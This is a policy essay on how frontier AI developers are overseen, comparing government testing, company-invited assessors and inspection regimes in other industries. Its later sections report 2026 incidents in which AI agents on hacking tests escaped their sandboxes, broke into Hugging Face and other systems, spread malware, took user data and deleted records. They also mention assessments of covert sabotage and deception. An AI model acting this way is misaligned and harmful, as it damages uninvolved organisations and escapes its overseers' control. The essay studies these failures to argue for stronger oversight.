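Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This may be a good example of verification, because officials tested the fix themselves. But Anthropic's summary gives no score or method for CAISI's tests, so readers have to rely on the company's account of what the officials concluded.

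When the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, it cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on releasing future models. The department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

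OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. Instead, it released the model to around 20 companies, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this a little differently in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shared the participants' names with the government. It accepted the limits as a short-term step but did not want them to become the long-term default.

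### A voluntary scheme or a licence?

The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as ruling out an FDA for AI, though it notes that the secret benchmark would be a useful foundation for one. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licence through the order, because the order cites no law that would allow it and Congress hasn't passed one.

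Critics with very different politics think the government has created a licence anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI had this in mind when it limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, strengthened the critics' case by writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

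Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the tests. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and lost access to the market anyway, and the voluntary framework didn't exist yet. The case does suggest that cooperating with the tests gave Anthropic little protection.

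The critics are mostly right about the effect. No law required OpenAI to get permission for GPT-5.6, but after 12 June a sensible company would have asked for it. However, the arrangement doesn't give a company the main benefit of a normal licence, reasonable confidence that an approved product can stay on sale unless the regulator finds a problem under known rules.

### Approval by an unpublished standard

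Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, know the details of the finished framework, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The government had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to AISI, a foreign government body. The June order against Anthropic, as the company described it, would have covered British testers too.

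Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them, and criminals might learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. The NRC similarly publishes the risk thresholds for its coloured findings.

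Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. The news site Forkast reports that AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 suggested jailbreaks potentially more severe than those in Fable 5, yet OpenAI released its model broadly. There may be a good explanation, such as OpenAI having fixed the problems or officials having learned from the first case that they had overreacted, but a biased decision would look the same from outside. Londoño thinks the process is worse than the FDA's in this respect, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and gives companies due process.

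If NSA specialists tested a model thoroughly and found it poor at hacking, their approval would be valuable information, even if they kept the score secret. But they would be judging only the version they received, during the weeks they had it. Nothing in the order lets officials visit the developer to check whether it later released the same version, or whether it kept a model that was better at hacking for its own use.

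### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** No. AISI and CAISI depend on agreements, and the American framework is formally voluntary. The US government can put heavy pressure on a company that refuses, but the agreements and the June order give it no right to enter.

2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Partly. Officials design their own tests, but the developer decides which unreleased models to offer.

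3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** They see the product, often without its safeguards, and they keep their own records of what it does. They have no general right to the company's records.

4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Neither, for unreleased models. After release, testers could use an ordinary customer account without telling the company, though they would then face the same filters as everyone else.

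5. **Can they question staff?** They have no right to. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, who could presumably ask them questions about the model.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** This is the best answer among the AI regimes so far. AISI has a large technical staff and has found serious weaknesses in leading models, while CAISI can draw on specialists from across the US government.

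7. **Can they stop the activity?** AISI can't. The US government stopped two models in June 2026, but with a law about exports that wasn't designed for AI safety. A developer that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the order didn't prevent Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally.

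## Can assessors invited by the company stand in for an inspector?

Government testers see a developer's models but not much of the company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let private assessors read internal documents and study models that only employees use. One of these assessors has shown that Anthropic's public account of its research was less informative than the private version. But the companies chose the assessors, negotiated the terms and can keep confidential material out of the assessors' reports.

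### METR at Anthropic

Amodei's September pledge gave the assessors a broad job. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, according to Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company computers and a workspace, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

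Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants outsiders to read the material and tell the public what they conclude.

Donations fund METR, and Anthropic doesn't pay its salaries, but AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could therefore withstand losing a company's goodwill financially, but would find it harder to replace access to that company's models.

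Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a company's employees might have to withdraw from auditing it.

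Gyges is right about authority, since no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026 and Anthropic still gave it desks in October. However, neither side thought the danger was high at the time. An assessor that wanted to publish evidence of a severe risk just before a major release would test Anthropic's tolerance more.

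### The first reports

On 5 November, METR published two reports about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed matters because a company whose models do much of the work of building the next ones may have less time to notice problems.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

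The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Nobody outside the company could have found this out by reading the published report more carefully.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether they had is one of the best questions an inspector with the same access could have asked, because a company's promises often depend on whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold.

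The public can check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR picked the right one.

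This is still an improvement on METR's previous exercise, which covered four companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one covering them together.

### OpenAI's four assessors

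Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge in September and also promised "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes something narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

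Each assessor has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
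| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and sample the model at different stages. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

Transluce has published the fullest terms. Its staff start in early December and have six weeks on site. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. Both sides intend a deeper assessment in early 2027, though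 they haven't settled the details.

If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report. This gives some protection against a manager who wants to hide a finding, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that only employees use, the finding would reach the committee but not the public. This gap matters because outsiders can't test those models themselves.

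Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Testing specific claims is sensible because a failed claim is harder to explain away than a general concern.

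Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This prevents a misunderstood conversation from becoming a published finding. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test and left no record, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

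On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. Such a right is important to readers, who might otherwise take a report of no problems to mean that the assessor had looked everywhere.

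Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks like contract work for OpenAI, because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it does little to verify OpenAI's statements for anyone else.

### The White House accord

These arrangements also help the companies keep a promise to the US government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to two deadlines:

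| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal safety team and hires an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Awkwardly, they have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could choose the auditor and what to audit, and wouldn't have to send the results to the government. The January standards could fill some of these gaps if they specify what auditors must check and who must receive the full report. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a company could satisfy the accord with a few assessments lasting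 weeks or months. A company that did less would break its promise without breaking the law, though after the events of June few developers will want to annoy the White House.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant traditionally chose and paid the auditor.

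Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

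- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The re-checks were quite a strong threat. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the engineers would re-measure at least one of them.

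Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they submitted were just below the legal limit. Across pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which brings the rate down to about 6%.

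The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the ordinary system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this modest improvement would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made the biggest reductions.

The lesson from Gujarat probably applies to AI too, because an assessor who depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's audits will start with the weakness that Gujarat removed, since the developer will hire the auditor. A central pool to pay assessors would be easy to copy. New York already plans to charge large developers for its new oversight office, and a similar fee could fund the pool.

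Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can assess a frontier model, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. Re-checks would need a second team with similar skills and the same access, but they may be worth the effort. If one of the government institutes repeated a random sample of an assessor's tests, readers would have less need to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see.

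AI auditing lacks two advantages that Gujarat had. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with legal limits, so the engineers could show that a reading was wrong. An assessor who thinks a developer has underestimated a risk is often making a judgement that another expert may dispute in good faith. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant when an audit found it over a limit. Honest audits might change AI companies' behaviour much less if nobody with legal power acts on the findings.

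The experiment also doesn't show how much each change contributed, so a government that copied only the central pool shouldn't expect the full effect.

### When should the auditor be a public body?

Stein and colleagues propose a three-step test for choosing between public and private auditors, based on their comparison of nine audit regimes:

1. **How critical is the audit?** It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are poorly understood, checking is expensive, or the auditor must see sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body, or private experts whom the government appoints.
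2. **Who can do it efficiently?** Private firms have an advantage if there are many audits to do and the information isn't sensitive.
3. **Which auditor fits?** The answers to the first two steps determine how much independence, staff, skill and access the auditor needs.

Private laboratories test most radio devices in the United States, because there are huge numbers of them and a faulty one seldom kills anyone. Public officials do much more of the checking in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity.

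Frontier AI looks critical on all four counts. In the worst case a model could help to kill many people, experts disagree about how likely that is, a thorough evaluation takes weeks of skilled work, and the evidence may include model weights or instructions for making weapons. Few companies train such models, so there are few audits and a public body could probably keep up with them. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in the deeper tests for severe risks, including tests of a model's internal workings. They would leave simpler benchmark tests and most audits of a company's management and security to private firms under public oversight.

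Stein and colleagues would accept assessors selected by the company only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither condition is met yet for frontier AI, so by their criteria a public body should be doing some of the work that Apollo and METR now do, even though both have the skills for it.

Leaving management audits to private firms is harder to defend. Stein and colleagues thought in 2024 that these audits seldom involve information that would harm the public if it got out. But METR's November assessment was largely about how Anthropic does research, and Anthropic considered most of the best evidence too sensitive to publish. The case for having an official examine the evidence is stronger if the public can't see it.

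The test also has a limited basis, because Stein and colleagues looked at who does the auditing in each industry, not at whether the auditing works. In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved, and regulators still certified the 737 MAX.

They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. If staffing were proportional to industry revenue, matching the FAA's auditing of aircraft would take 600 to 900 people, and matching the FDA's auditing of medical devices would take 100 to 200. They call these first, rough estimates and base them on AI industry revenue of $25 billion in 2024, a figure that is now far too low. Revenue is also a poor guide to staffing, since a company with ten times the sales doesn't need ten times as many inspectors.

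Instead of hiring every inspector itself, a government could appoint and pay existing assessors, as the EU's AI Office may already do for model evaluations. The same six people from METR could then do much the same work at Anthropic, but the company would no longer have the right to make them leave.

### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** No. The assessors aren't officials, and both companies can refuse to renew the arrangements.

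2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Partly. METR has wide freedom at Anthropic. At OpenAI, each assessor works on an agreed subject and needs the company's approval to go beyond it.

3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** Yes, and often more of both than government testers have a right to see. METR compared Anthropic's public report with the private one, and Transluce will read OpenAI's transcripts and its models' raw reasoning.

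4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** METR's presence at Anthropic is meant to be continuous. OpenAI's assessors come for fixed periods that the company knows about in advance.

5. **Can they question staff?** Yes, at both companies. At OpenAI, the rule on confirming what employees say makes the answers harder to publish.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** They are competent, but there are few of them. Six people can't follow everything at a company the size of Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has also pointed out that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

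7. **Can they stop the activity?** No. They can publish a warning, subject to redactions, and hope that the company, its customers or a government acts on it. When Boeing employees check a part on the FAA's behalf, the FAA can overrule them or ground the aircraft, but no public authority has that role behind METR or Apollo.

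## How did regulators learn of the 2026 incidents?

Regulators learned of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 mainly from the companies responsible, sometimes months late. In these incidents, AI agents taking hacking tests got out of their test environments and into the computer systems of real organisations. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Officials are known to have discovered only one case themselves, which happened in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

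### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that only employees used. OpenAI ran them without their usual safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

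In a later technical report, OpenAI gave these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down |
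| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
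| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had therefore detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI told the public a day after making the connection, but its first account was incomplete. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI included the alerts of June and early July in the technical report and conceded there that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

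It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies, but gave no dates.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth was discovered later.

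| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model gets into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the three other cases happens |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all hacking tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three cases |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations, though it can't reach one of them |
| 30 July | It tells the public |
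| August | It finds the January case while gathering records for METR |
| 9 September | It publishes the fourth case |

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the partner's test environment had given them access, and neither company knew. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

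Anthropic told the public about the first three cases within a week of learning of them, but it took about three months to notice the April case and about seven to notice the January one. Its first search missed the January case because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, the same completeness problem that drug inspectors face. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

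Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It also disclosed that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July it had said only that this model took passwords and similar credentials and got into a database.

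In late July, KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not mean they had no similar cases. Two of the developers it named, Meta and Google, soon confirmed that they did. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

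### Was anyone required to report?

Regulators probably did not learn of the incidents through mandatory reports under California's SB 53. A state official has said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold, and KQED reported that OpenAI had no duty to report it. A company could have reported voluntarily, but outsiders couldn't easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

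A proposed federal law has a similar gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But the bill requires companies to report only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the breach happened during such testing. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had announced the breach, which probably explains the gap.

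The EU rules are harder to apply. The duty to report serious incidents was already in force in July, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. Whether that duty covered these incidents depends partly on whether the AI Act applies to testing at all, which lawyers dispute.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

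Benifei seems to be essentially right. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and published its post the next day, so it could have warned the EU at most about a day before it told the public. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts are true if the notice came after the post. There is no public evidence that any regulator heard about the alerts of June and early July in time to prevent the breach.

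### The Commission's questions

*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) revealed on 9 October that the European Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the Commission. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

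Months after the incidents, the Commission still had to ask the companies how many there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Members of the scientific panel were concerned that many more incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

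People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, also sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

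### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether this exemption protects OpenAI and Anthropic.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. Its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service. He thinks the lawmakers never foresaw this problem.

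A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the EU would want such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

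OpenAI could argue that the Act placed no duties on it for the prototype that did most of the hacking, because it never intended to release that model. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers were already using, though OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards in the customers' version.

If Scannell is right, the Act does not cover the stage at which companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. An inspector checking compliance with the Act would then have little to enforce at that stage, even with good access.

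### What an inspector might have seen

No inspector was present, so whether one would have prevented these incidents is conjecture. The companies' own accounts provide a basis for guessing what an inspector could have found.

Anthropic's problem was probably the easier one to catch. An inspector could have asked an engineer to try to open a public website from the test machine, much as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant checks that a valve is really closed. The check might have taken a few minutes. The inspector would have needed access to the testing partner as well as to Anthropic, just as the FAA has access to Boeing's suppliers.

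Reading a sample of transcripts would have worked much less well. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved an intrusion. If the inspector had drawn 300 runs at random, her chance of seeing any of the six would have been about 1.3%.

An inspector might also have noticed weaknesses in Anthropic's general approach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. After most tests, it ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. It now expects partners to verify before every hacking test that the environment is sealed, which an inspector could have asked for in January.

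At OpenAI, the security records would have been more useful than the settings, which might not have helped because the agents escaped through a software flaw nobody had known about. An inspector who read the records every week, as nuclear inspectors read a plant's list of problems, could have seen by 6 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and asked why the tests were about to resume. With the power to stop the tests, she might have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

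But OpenAI's staff had those records and let the tests continue. The company reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. An inspector could easily have made the same mistake, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did with the rust. Unlike OpenAI's staff, though, she would have had nothing to lose by delaying the tests.

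### What the companies found themselves

The companies did much of what people would want an inspector to do. Anthropic found all four of its cases, including intrusions the victims had missed, and published them with a full transcript of the worst. It also agreed to let METR read its records and interview employees. OpenAI published an unflattering timeline and invited METR and Redwood Research to study its models' behaviour. No public inspectorate could have read 481 million transcripts without the company's own software and models, so inspectors would depend on developers to do most of the searching.

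However, Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had announced a breach, and OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after the victim had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, so it might have discovered the breach anyway, but by then the attack was over. A regulator that waits for announcements would miss incidents at developers that never looked for them, or that found them and kept quiet.

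Heavy fines could make this worse, because a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds in its old transcripts has a reason not to read them. If the Commission opens proceedings, it could reduce this risk by being more lenient with a company that promptly reports its own incident than with one that hides it.

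## Should frontier AI have an inspecting regulator?

Frontier AI should probably have an inspecting regulator, at least to check whether developers do what they say in writing. Inspections have made companies behave better in other industries, and so few companies train frontier models that a government could afford to watch each one closely. The case for letting officials decide which models are safe enough to release is weaker.

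### Do inspections change what companies do?

Inspectors often visit companies that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so comparing the years before and after a visit would overstate the effect of inspections. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

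David Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), describes how he, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 firms that received these visits with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and regions. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

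The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence on sales was less precise, compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

Levine calls this a randomised controlled trial, the gold standard of evidence. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rated the evidence only as moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the agency's lottery and lost, so they had to find similar firms themselves. The department's lower rating is right, but injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably did cause much of the fall in injuries.

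An experiment in Gujarat had a less encouraging result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator there to double the rate of inspections at some plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly better. (The same economists ran the experiment on auditors' pay.)

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it went to half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones it thought dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimated that visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have helped too.

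California's inspections were also random, so targeting can't fully explain why they worked better. One likely reason is that the Gujarat plants were already receiving visits, whereas the California study compared an inspection with none. A company probably learns more from its first visit than from its fourth. Incentives may also matter, because an employer who repairs a dangerous machine saves on injury costs, while a factory that installs a filter mostly benefits its neighbours.

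Frontier AI has something in common with both. No public inspector is known to have examined a developer from the inside, so early visits might achieve a lot. But outsiders would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, which gives developers less reason to fix problems on their own. The Gujarat result also favours letting inspectors follow up their suspicions rather than work through a fixed list.

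Neither study can show whether inspections prevent rare disasters. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so it can't be counted the way injuries can. Counting smaller AI incidents instead could be misleading. Levine avoided companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after an inspection. Similarly, an AI company that improved its monitoring would probably report more incidents.

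### When is supervision justified?

Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry, because officials with wide discretion can misuse it. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only under three conditions:

- No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
- The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve the goal.

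He thinks frontier AI meets all three. Rigid rules would soon be out of date, and lawsuits may not deal well with harm to a whole society, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, and supervisors could watch for them without restricting companies much in the meantime.

Under Wills's proposal, a law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, then ask for more information about anything that worried them and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. They would use their stronger powers, such as delaying a release, if they later found a serious risk.

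It is hard to show that weaker oversight would fail, because Illinois's audits don't start until 2028 and no country has tried a public inspectorate that can enter a developer's offices but can't block a release. The incidents of 2026 support Wills's view that regulators need information, since no regulator is known to have heard about OpenAI's early alerts in time. They are weaker evidence that officials need wide discretion, because a simple rule requiring companies to check that their test environments are sealed might have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

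### What bank examiners do

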